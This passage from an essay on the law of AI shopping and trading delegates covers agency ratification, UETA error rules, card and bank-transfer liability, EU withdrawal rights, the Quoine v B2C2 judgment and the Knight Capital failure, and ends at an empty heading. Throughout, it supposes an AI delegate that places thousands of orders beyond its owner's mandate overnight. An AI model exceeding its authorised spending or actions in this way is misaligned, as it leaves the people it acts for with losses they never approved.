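Suppose that by nine o'clock half of the overnight orders are for card that now sells for £55, and half for card that now sells for £45. If all 5,000 orders bound him, he would gain £12,500 on the first half and lose the same on the second. If he can ratify the first half and disown the second, he keeps the £12,500. The sellers as a group lose that amount, because they hand over the card that rose in price and keep the card that fell. When prices move at random, the value of such an option grows roughly with the square root of the waiting time, so a four-day wait is worth about twice as much to the principal as a one-day wait.

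That calculation works only if he can choose contract by contract. Under section 4.07 of the Restatement, a ratification must cover the whole of an act, contract or other single transaction. UNIDROIT's commentary explains that accepting only part of a contract amounts to proposing a different one, which the third party is free to refuse. DeMott found that most legal systems agree, although Dutch law may require a third party to accept partial ratification where this would limit its losses.

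The rule in section 4.07 prevents the owner from keeping the cheap boxes in an order and rejecting the expensive ones, but it does not obviously prevent him from keeping one order and rejecting another. If the 5,000 purchases are separate contracts, he can presumably ratify or reject each one. If he had to ratify all or none of them, the gains and losses in the example would cancel out and his option would be worth nothing. The rule's protection for sellers therefore depends on how the delegate happened to divide up its buying. A seller could argue that its 20 orders were one transaction, and would have a decent argument if they earned a volume discount together, but the seller would struggle to tie them to orders from the other 249 sellers.

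Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies a contract also takes on the legal consequences of any unauthorised statements that persuaded the third party to agree. If the delegate won a discount by claiming that the shop would reorder every month, the owner cannot keep the discount and disown the claim. Before ratifying, he would have to read the negotiation as well as the order, which would take more than 30 seconds.

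In US cases, DeMott observes, the third party is almost always the one who relies on ratification, to hold the principal to something. Her example of a principal using it to bind a third party is a French case from 1860, which she calls relatively rare. Speculating on one unauthorised order was seldom worth the trouble when somebody had to check the market and write a letter. With an AI delegate, it could take little effort. A second program could compare all 5,000 orders with the morning's prices and ratify the profitable ones within minutes. The owner would then benefit, at the sellers' expense, from the same speed that takes away his time to object.

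### What the sellers can do about it

Under section 4.05 of the Restatement, a ratification has no effect if it comes after events that would make it unfair to the third party. The section lists three such events: the third party has shown that it wants to withdraw, circumstances have changed so much that binding it would be inequitable, or a deadline that fixes its rights has passed.

Common-law countries disagree about whether a third party can withdraw before the principal ratifies. In the United States it can, apparently even if it knew that the agent lacked authority, but in England it cannot. The English rule comes from *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), in which a supposed agent accepted an offer without authority and the person who had made the offer then tried to withdraw it. The principal later ratified the acceptance, and the withdrawal failed because the ratification took effect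 from the date of the acceptance. *The Rule in Bolton v. Lambert*, a note in the *Canadian Bar Review*, records that Lord Justice Fry called the decision "remarkable" and thought it raised practical as well as legal difficulties.

Other systems let the third party demand an answer. In Germany the principal has two weeks from receiving the demand to reply. According to the text of section 177 of the German Civil Code published by LawEuro, he must reply to the third party itself, and anything he told the agent before the demand no longer counts. If he says nothing, the law treats him as having refused. Article 2.2.9 of UNIDROIT's principles lets the third party set a reasonable deadline for ratification. The third party may also announce, before any ratification, that it refuses to be bound, provided it neither knew nor ought to have known that the agent lacked authority. The official commentary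 explains that without this right to refuse, only the principal could speculate on the market. UNIDROIT (2016) kept the article. The table draws on DeMott's 2009 comparison and on UNIDROIT's text.

| Rules | Principal's time to ratify | Third party's defence |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Restatement) | Until ratification would be unfair to the third party | May withdraw before ratification |
| England | A reasonable time | No right to withdraw |
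| Germany | Two weeks after a demand | May demand an answer; may withdraw if it did not know that authority was missing |
| Netherlands | General limitation period, or a reasonable time after a demand | May demand an answer; may not withdraw just to get a better deal |
| UNIDROIT | No fixed limit unless the third party sets one | May set a deadline; may refuse in advance if it had no reason to know |

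Belgium, in DeMott's survey, had no time limit at all, though a long silence could itself count as ratification there.

For the overnight orders, the effect of silence matters more than the number of days. If all 250 sellers send German-style demands on Monday, the owner has ten working days, or 80 hours, to respond. He can read 9,600 orders in that time, so he could get through 5,000 but not 20,000. Any order he doesn't reach counts as refused, so he loses only bargains he might have kept. Under an early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, another set of model rules, a principal who did not answer in time had ratified. The same backlog would then have left him with thousands of contracts. A later version reversed this default. The drafters were presumably thinking of one contract at a time, where the default matters less because answering a single letter is easy.

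These defences help only a seller who knows that something is wrong. According to UNIDROIT's commentary, the third party normally does not know that the agent lacked authority. A seller who received 20 routine orders at 3 a.m. has no reason to withdraw or send a demand, so the owner can wait without pressure to decide. The owner is the obvious person to warn the seller, but he has a reason to keep quiet if he is watching prices. *Foster v. Rockwell* deals with that by treating his delay as assent.

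An ordinary price change between the order and nine o'clock probably does not make ratification unfair under section 4.05. If every price change did, the principal would not have the option that worries DeMott. A seller accepts risks like a £5 rise on a £50 box whenever it agrees a price. Ratification could be unfair if the goods lose or gain most of their value within hours, as tickets can on the day of a concert, or if the seller has turned away another buyer for its only item. A court would have to look at each contract, and it could reach several different answers across 5,000 orders. The total number of orders does not itself make ratification unfair to a seller who has only 20 of them.

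A seller whose contract the owner repudiates would normally seek compensation from the agent. Under UNIDROIT's rules, an agent who acts without authority must put an innocent third party in the position it would have had if the authority had been real, including lost profit. Because an AI delegate has no money to pay this compensation, judges have a practical reason to find apparent authority where they might not have if the agent were a human clerk. Each such finding binds the owner to a purchase they could otherwise have repudiated.

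### If the software is not an agent

All of this assumes that the law of agency applies to an AI delegate, although under the Restatement only persons can be agents. Kleinberger (2011), a US textbook, excludes machines and computer programs even when they serve as intermediaries. Actual authority is also hard to apply, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is not obvious what would count as a reasonable belief held by a program.

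Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, reports that many scholars find agency law a natural framework for AI agents, while many others object that it presumes a human agent. Her own objection is that agency law has no adequate way to deal with developers, whom she calls "shadow principals" because they go on influencing what the agent does while it supposedly acts for the user. She would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Her point raises the question of whose knowledge should count in ratification. A developer's monitoring system might flag the card orders at 2 a.m., seven hours before the owner hears of them. It would be harsh to count the owner's time to object from 2 a.m., but no rule for human agents quite covers the situation.

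Tallarita (2025), in *The Logic of Ratification (from Justinian to Elon Musk)*, describes ratification as "delegation that survives a misstep". That description fits the overnight orders well enough, although he is writing about corporate law. Existing doctrine is narrower. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about unsolicited text messages in which the court held that an act can be ratified only if the person who did it was an agent or claimed to be one. A delegate that logs in to the shop's account and enters the owner's name doesn't claim to be an agent, and the seller thinks the owner is placing the order. DeMott notes that US law allows a principal to ratify even when the third party did not know it was dealing with an agent, while English law does not. It is unclear whether the English rule would apply to this kind of purchase.

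If the delegate is only a tool, its orders are most likely the owner's own. Nobody would have exceeded any authority, and the owner would have nothing to ratify or repudiate. He would be in the same position as someone who typed 5,000 instead of 5. To get out of the orders, he would need another ground, such as a statutory right to undo automated contracts or the law of mistake, which Singapore's Court of Appeal considered for computer-made trades in *Quoine v B2C2*.

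## When an automated transaction can be undone afterwards

Even if the overnight orders count as the print shop owner's own, he may be able to undo some of them. Possible grounds include a US statute on errors in electronic contracts, the rules on cards and bank transfers, the European right to return goods bought online, and the general law of mistake.

### Contracts that no person has read

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that this definition is broad. It covers software that reorders stock automatically and could well cover the newest AI shopping assistants.

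Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters reasoned that the intention a contract needs comes from the way people program and use the machines. The print shop's owner therefore cannot avoid the overnight orders just by proving he was asleep, but he keeps any defence that ordinary contract law gives him.

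ICT Policy Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions* (2009) reproduces a statute under which a party who deals with an electronic agent is not bound by the terms unless a human representative could have reviewed them beforehand. A seller could probably meet this test by displaying its terms, whether or not anyone was available to read them.

### Whose error counts

Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual undo some automated transactions that he entered into by mistake. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is that state's version. The individual must have made an error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person", and that agent must have given him no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When he learns of the error, he must promptly tell the other person about it and say that he did not intend to be bound. He must take reasonable steps to return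 whatever he received, or destroy it if the other person asks him to, and he must not have used it or gained any benefit or value from it. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* joins the conditions on notice, return and use with "and", so he loses the right if he fails even one of them.

Suppose a man wants one box of card from a website and types 100 by mistake. If the site accepts the order without a confirmation page, he can cancel even weeks later, as long as he acts promptly once he learns of the error. He cannot cancel if he has already cut the card. The drafters also ruled out cancellation when the goods have changed in value before he can return them, or when he has bought information and read it. A page asking him to confirm "100 boxes" would have removed his right to cancel, even if he clicked through without looking. The drafters wanted businesses that sell through machines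 to add such pages, because a machine may ship the goods before anyone can correct the order.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply this rule to companies that provide AI shopping assistants. They argue that customers can reverse a mistaken purchase, such as 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, if the assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The parties cannot vary section 10(2) by contract, so a disclaimer would not help the provider. They conclude that providers should let customers review each purchase before it becomes final. They add that a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably adopted the purchase.

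The case of the mugs does not fit the wording of the section very well, because the assistant made the error, not the individual, and it was acting for the customer rather than the seller.

On a narrow reading, section 10(2) covers only mistakes a person makes themselves. The drafters called an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and left it to any security procedure the parties had agreed on, or to the law of mistake. On that reading, the man who typed 100 could cancel under the section, but not if his delegate had placed the order.

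A broader reading relies on another part of the Act, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters counted the acts of a person's electronic agent, which they called his tool, as his own. If the delegate's order is the owner's act, perhaps an error in it is his error too. The Future of Privacy Forum seems to read the section this way, suggesting that individuals may avoid transactions their agents entered into if they had no chance to correct an error, even if they did not make the error themselves.

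The narrow reading has better support, because the drafters considered machine errors and dealt with them elsewhere. Attribution determines whose order it is, not who made the mistake. But Stern and Greenwood describe the effects of these rules as "largely untested", so a court could still choose the broad reading.

The section can also cover AI assistants if the assistant is treated as its provider's electronic agent. A customer who types "100 mugs" into the assistant by mistake has then dealt with another person's electronic agent, so the section covers his typing error, though not errors the assistant makes. It gives him rights only against the provider, who received the mistaken instruction. The merchant received a clear order for 100 mugs, so unless the provider is also the seller, the customer may be able to cancel his instruction and still have to pay for the mugs.

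Section 10(2) therefore gives sellers a clear reason to add a review step, but it affects providers of delegates mostly through uncertainty, because they cannot know which reading a court will adopt and cannot remove the risk by contract. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, and that many of their platforms still do not operate fully independently, partly for this reason. Stern and Greenwood's advice is sensible even if their account of the law proves too generous to customers.

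A review step may also protect the provider more than the customer. Stern and Greenwood ask whether a purchase can be final before the user has had time to review it, and how much time would be reasonable. The statute sets no minimum review time. If a delegate clicks through a seller's confirmation page in a fraction of a second, the seller can argue that it offered a chance to correct the order, even though no person saw the page. It is also harder to argue that a customer ratified a purchase by leaving an error uncorrected if he never opened the review screen, because ratification requires knowledge.

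If the print shop is a company, section 10(2) does not help it, because that section protects only individuals. Section 10(1) also covers companies. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a consumer and an online retailer who agree on a spending limit for the consumer's agent. If the retailer accepted an order over the limit without checking, it might lose the sale. The shop could make such agreements with its regular suppliers, but it had never dealt with any of the 250 sellers before that night.

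### When the delegate has the card

Someone who cannot undo a purchase may still try to get the money back through a bank. In the United States, the result depends largely on how the delegate paid.

If the transaction used a consumer's debit card or bank account, Regulation E applies. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or password to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers, whereas a consumer whose debit card is stolen generally loses at most $50 if he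 reports it within two business days of finding out.

Commentators disagree about how Regulation E applies to AI delegates. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* finds no clear framework in it for an agent that exceeds its instructions. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, considers the position between the user and the bank largely settled, and against the user. Goodwin probably has the better argument, because the consumer bears the loss whether or not the delegate's actions are attributed to another "person". If that person is the company that runs the delegate, the consumer gave it the card, so the exception for people who were given the card applies. If there is no such person because the delegate is only software, the exception cannot apply, but the transfer was never unauthorised, since no person other than the consumer initiated it.

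The consumer can limit further losses by notifying the bank. Notice given outside business hours counts, but the CFPB's commentary does not require banks to keep their telephone lines open around the clock. If a delegate makes ten $50 payments a minute, the consumer loses $500 for every minute on hold. A consumer who discovers the problem at midnight and finds the line closed until eight could have an empty account by morning. If he knows how, he would do better to switch off the delegate's access himself.

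The Truth in Lending Act (TILA) and its implementing rule, Regulation Z, give consumers more scope to reverse a charge made by credit card. A charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably includes charges made by a delegate that exceeded its mandate. However, the consumer can dispute a charge for goods or services that he did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. He generally has 60 days to do so from the first statement that shows the charge. The card issuer then investigates and credits his account if the dispute succeeds.

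In practice, Goodwin expects merchants to bear these losses. It warns that a buyer who dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim non-acceptance. Merchants with too many disputes risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. A rule that lets principals undo thousands of purchases could therefore lead merchants to turn AI delegates away.

Businesses that pay by bank transfer have much weaker protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour a payment even if nobody authorised it. A delegate that holds the firm's credentials will pass this check whether or not the payment is sensible. The firm has a right to cancel a payment only if its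 notice gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before accepting the order. With an instant payment, the firm may have only seconds to give that notice. After that, it generally needs the bank's agreement to cancel.

The user might still have a claim against the company that provides the delegate. Goodwin considers this the more serious legal risk because no statute settles it. A court would have to look at what the user asked for, how the delegate interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin gives the example of a delegate that books a connecting flight which meets every condition the user gave, but leaves one hour to clear customs and check in the bags again. The user could argue that he obviously wanted a ticket he could use. Visa now requires providers to verify the user's instruction and keep records of each transaction, which should make such disputes easier to decide and also helps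 a provider prove that its delegate did exactly what the user asked.

### Fourteen days to change one's mind

European Union law gives consumers a broader right. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys from a trader online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the date of the contract for services. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing that the consumer is withdrawing, although it can wait until the goods come back or the consumer proves that he has sent them. The consumer normally pays the return postage, as well as any loss of value if he has used the goods more than he needed to inspect them.

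This rule suits automated purchases quite well. The two-week period starts on delivery, so a consumer who never reads the delegate's log can still cancel once the goods arrive. He does not have to prove that the delegate exceeded its mandate, which means nobody needs to work out what instructions he gave it.

Linklaters' *Digital Commerce Redefined* nonetheless lists the application of cooling-off periods to agents' purchases as an open question. If the contract is the consumer's own, the directive should cover it in the usual way. It is harder to say whether a trader has told the consumer about the right to withdraw when only the delegate saw the notice. This matters to traders because the right lasts up to a further 12 months if they fail to provide that information.

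The exceptions cover several things people might ask a delegate to buy. Consumers cannot withdraw from hotel bookings, car rentals or tickets to events on fixed dates. They also cannot return made-to-order goods or food that spoils quickly, and they lose the right to withdraw from a download if they agreed to start it at once and accepted that this would end the right. The directive also excludes goods and services whose price moves with financial markets, because buyers could otherwise wait two weeks to see whether the price rose. It mostly does not apply to passenger transport. Businesses have no right of withdrawal under the directive, so it would not help the print shop even if all 250 sellers were in Europe.

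The table compares these rules for a purchase by a delegate that went beyond its mandate.

| Rule | What the principal can undo | By when | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10(2) | An individual's own error with another person's system; possibly his delegate's error | Promptly after he learns of it | The seller, who gets the goods back |
| Regulation E | Nothing already paid; he can only stop later transfers | Before the next transfer | The consumer |
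| TILA and Regulation Z | A credit card charge for something not accepted or not delivered as agreed | 60 days from the first statement | The merchant |
| UCC Article 4A | A payment order the bank has not yet accepted | Before the bank accepts it | The business that paid |
| EU right of withdrawal | Most online purchases by consumers | 14 days from delivery, or from the contract for services | The seller, apart from return postage |

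### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

When none of these rules helps, the owner has to rely on the general law of mistake. Under the US test, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a person who was mistaken about a basic assumption may be able to get out of a contract if the mistake seriously harmed her and she did not bear the risk of it. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or the mistake must make enforcing the contract unconscionable. They imagine an assistant that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would have no reason to suspect a mistake unless, for example, the booking mentioned Texas.

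If the hotel's software accepted the booking, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) and believed that nobody had raised it before in a case about algorithmic trading.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its program set those offers by checking prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. An alert should have reported the failure, but somebody had disabled it.

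Over the next six days, customers gradually used up the existing offers. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr Tomita, had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. By 19 April, so few offers remained that Quoine's system wrongly calculated that the two might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran with little human involvement. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the software had too few offers to work from. The normal rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the roughly 12 bitcoin it was worth at the normal rate. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system had sold around 3,000 on its behalf.

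The trades took place around midnight. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked it to call him urgently. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the transfers between the accounts, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that Quoine breached its contract by cancelling the trades. Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible" once the exchange had notified the user, and the majority held that this applied to Quoine as well as to its customers. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had posted it without telling users that their contract had changed. The majority added that the statement would not have covered these trades anyway, because both sides' programs had quoted the prices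 they were designed to quote.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken. In Singapore, one party's mistake can make a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. If the other party merely ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. The majority thought that Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken about the circumstances of the trades rather than their terms, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

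Since no person took part in the trades, the majority judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They counted his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. They would also count what anyone running the program learned in that period, because a firm that discovers a mistake should not be able to leave its software on and profit. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep his software running and protect his firm in unusual conditions, that he had not designed it to exploit errors, and that he learned of the fault only after the trades.

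Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test required the programmer to foresee the future. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening at midnight would have thought. He found the answer obvious, since Boonen himself had recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not believe that people who trade through them accept the risk of every malfunction. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades, particularly since nobody had argued that this would harm B2C2 or an innocent third party.

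The majority answered that the traders had chosen to make contracts through software without bargaining for a right to review or cancel the results, and that a court should not give them that right afterwards.

Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts, but it would rarely help a delegate's owner because it requires a mistake that is obvious from the transaction itself. Here, each seller of card saw only a few routine orders at ordinary prices, not the absurd total.

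It is also unclear how the majority's test would work for an AI delegate. The judges relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. A delegate built on a language model may not do that, and no programmer chose the prices it offers. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own". The part about later knowledge is easier to apply. A seller that noticed a buyer's delegate paying ten times the list price, and left its sales software running to profit from the mistake, could lose the contracts made after it noticed.

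### Resale, insolvency and payments nobody can recall

Quoine could reverse the trades within a day because it controlled the accounts on its own exchange, but it had no legal right to do so. The owner of a delegate that pays in stablecoins may be entitled to a refund but unable to reverse the payment himself. Even if a court agrees that he is owed the money, he first has to find the seller, who usually has to be the one to send it back.

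Fast resale makes reversal harder still. In the hours before Quoine acted, B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance accepted that a court could refuse to undo a trade if an innocent buyer had since acquired the coins. The owner would then have to claim money instead. Event tickets and software licences can also change hands within minutes, though a warehouse of card would take longer to sell.

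Someone with a claim for money can recover only what the other side can pay. The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected the trial judge's finding that Quoine held its customers' bitcoin on trust, which would normally have protected the bitcoin from Quoine's other creditors. B2C2 therefore had only a claim against the company, with no right to particular coins, and might have recovered little if Quoine had gone bankrupt. A buyer who has returned goods and is waiting for a refund runs a similar risk. Paying by credit card reduces that risk, because the buyer can dispute the charge with the card issuer even if the seller has gone out of business.

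The number of sellers also matters. If the print shop's owner had to spend half an hour disputing £1,000 with each of the 250 sellers, he would need 125 hours, or about three working weeks. If one seller in 50 had gone out of business, he would lose £5,000 however good his legal case was.

When a consumer buys ordinary goods from a solvent shop, being able to return them can be a good substitute for the lost time to review the purchase. Two weeks from delivery to change one's mind is far longer than the owner had before the paper merchant's van left. But a right to return goods doesn't slow the delegate down, and the buyer may be short of money for weeks while he waits for refunds.

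Businesses have few of these rights unless they negotiate them. The print shop could ask its regular suppliers for a right to cancel any order within 24 hours, and the majority's reasoning in *Quoine* suggests that a court would enforce it. The owner would also have to limit the delegate to suppliers who had agreed.

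## What automated trading shows about losing the time to react

Stockbrokers let software place orders long before AI delegates existed, so financial regulators have already had to decide what should replace the time people once had to step in. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made share trades that nobody had asked for over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

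### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and never retested the function.

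From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On the server that was missed, the flag still started Power Peg.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they came in.

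When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight could not match to a customer's order. Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

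The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Customer orders sent to those servers then set off Power Peg there too. The SEC says the trading lasted "approximately 45 minutes", but it doesn't give the clock time of this mistake or of when Knight stopped the orders.

By then, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It first put its loss at $440 million, which Popper (2012) described as "$10 million a minute". That rate is an average, and Knight took much of the loss afterwards, when it closed the positions. It later put the loss at $461.1 million, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

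In terms of the exposure formula, the router made about 5.3 million trades an hour for 45 minutes and lost an average of $115 per trade, an amount a clerk could lose on one bad order.

### Which of the four steps failed

Before the market opened, the failure was in learning (L). Knight had 89 minutes after the first email to fix the server at no cost, but nobody read the email, so the firm learned no more from it than the print shop's owner learns from an unopened log.

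After 9:30, L was close to zero, and the main problem became understanding (U). Staff could see that something was badly wrong but not what. They acted as if they had to finish the diagnosis first, although they could have disconnected the router without knowing why it was malfunctioning. SMARS carried about 1% of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have let customers down, which may be why nobody did it at once. Knight also had no written procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The decision (D) therefore came late, and the first attempt to carry one out (E) made matters worse.

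Better staff work would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. At the average rate of loss, a response within five minutes would still have cost about $50 million. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, so only an automatic block could have enforced the limit in time.

Knight had received a less costly warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices. The firm changed the system involved and added a checklist item, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

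### What regulators require instead of a person's reaction

The main US rule on automatic limits, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Each broker sets its own limits, but it must review its controls every year and have its chief executive certify them.

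Knight's compliance department had decided that the firm met these requirements, after an assessment that mostly listed its existing controls. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million. A legal duty to have automatic limits is therefore weak evidence that a firm has working ones.

Under the EU standard RTS 6, as summarised in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), firms that trade by algorithm must check orders before sending them and must also have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm can use the switch before anyone has found the fault, which addresses the problem Knight's staff had, but it cannot undo trades that have already gone through.

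Exchanges can also halt trading. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. Exchanges then extended halts to individual shares, first through single-stock circuit breakers and later through Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which Moise and Flaherty (2017) describe as the breakers' intended replacement. LULD sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and no trade may take place outside it. According to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band for shares above $3 is 5% either side for the first tier, broadly the large companies, and 10% for the second. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower edge, or the best bid rises to the upper one, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) still gives those times, and the exchange may extend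 the pause by another five minutes.

A separate breaker stops the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls far enough in a day. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) and *Circuit Breaker*, a help page from the broker Webull, list the same three trigger levels.

Protection will be weaker at night, when fewer people are watching. Exchanges expect to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), fixed price bands of at least 20% will apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., but trading will not pause automatically when a price reaches one. An exchange may choose to halt trading in a share, and the halt then lasts for the rest of the night.

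As a last safeguard, exchanges may cancel "clearly erroneous" trades after they happen, mainly on the basis of price. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of the US brokerage regulator FINRA, a trade qualifies if its price differs by more than a set amount from a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. The trader's intent is irrelevant. On Nasdaq, a firm has 30 minutes from the trade to ask for a review (Federal Register, 2009), though Nasdaq may accept requests up to 60 minutes after the most extreme trades, mainly those outside normal hours.

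Exchanges have since narrowed their power to cancel trades. In the Federal Register (2022), Nasdaq announced that trades inside the price bands during market hours would stand, apart from a few listed exceptions such as a wrong reference price. It argued that the bands give better protection because they prevent bad trades. It kept its wider power to cancel trades made outside those hours.

| Control | Trigger | Effect |
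|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits (Rule 15c3-5) | An order over the broker's preset limits, or one that looks mistaken or duplicated | The order never reaches the market |
| Kill switch (EU, RTS 6) | The firm uses it | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders |
| Single-share pause | 15 seconds at the edge of the price band | Five-minute pause, which the exchange may extend by five |
| Overnight bands (from 6 December 2026) | A price at least 20% from the evening's reference prices | No trade outside the band, but no automatic pause |
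| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes, once a day for each level |
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 20% at any time | Trading ends for the day |
| Cancellation | A price too far from the reference price, and usually a request within 30 minutes | The trade is void |

In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC in 2012, said that the new halts and cancellation rules had limited the effects of Knight's failure. These measures limited the effects on the market more than the cost to Knight. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight had to keep most of its trades because their prices looked normal individually. The 30-minute limit for disputing trades would also have been a problem, because it had already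 passed for trades from the first 15 minutes by the time the router stopped.

Still, a trader knows the cancellation rule in advance. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the exchange cancelled trades without such a rule in its contract and lost the case.

### Nobody approves the orders one by one

Most of these rules apply an automatic limit before the trade, and none requires a person to approve each order. A reviewer spending 30 seconds on each of Knight's 4 million trades would have needed nearly 17 working years to read them all. People instead choose and certify the limits beforehand, and decide afterward whether to restart. They also make a few decisions that can't easily be reduced to a number, such as whether to press the kill switch or halt a share overnight.

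It is harder to say how well the automatic part works. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges cite their own studies and the SEC's as showing that price bands reduced volatility. That finding is about markets as a whole, so it doesn't show how much a single firm's own limits would save it. The exchanges also concede that bands can keep a price from moving when it should.

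Two other devices, the speed bump and the frequent batch auction, are meant to make trading fairer between fast and slow traders, but neither gives a principal a chance to object to what his own software is doing. A speed bump is a tiny delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The US exchange IEX made it well known with a delay of 350 millionths of a second, intended to stop the fastest traders from exploiting prices that others have not yet had time to update. No person can review anything in that time, and Knight's router would have sent just as many orders through a speed bump, each a fraction of a second later. A frequent batch auction collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and fills them all at a single price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage.

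### Fifteen published AI traders without the usual limits

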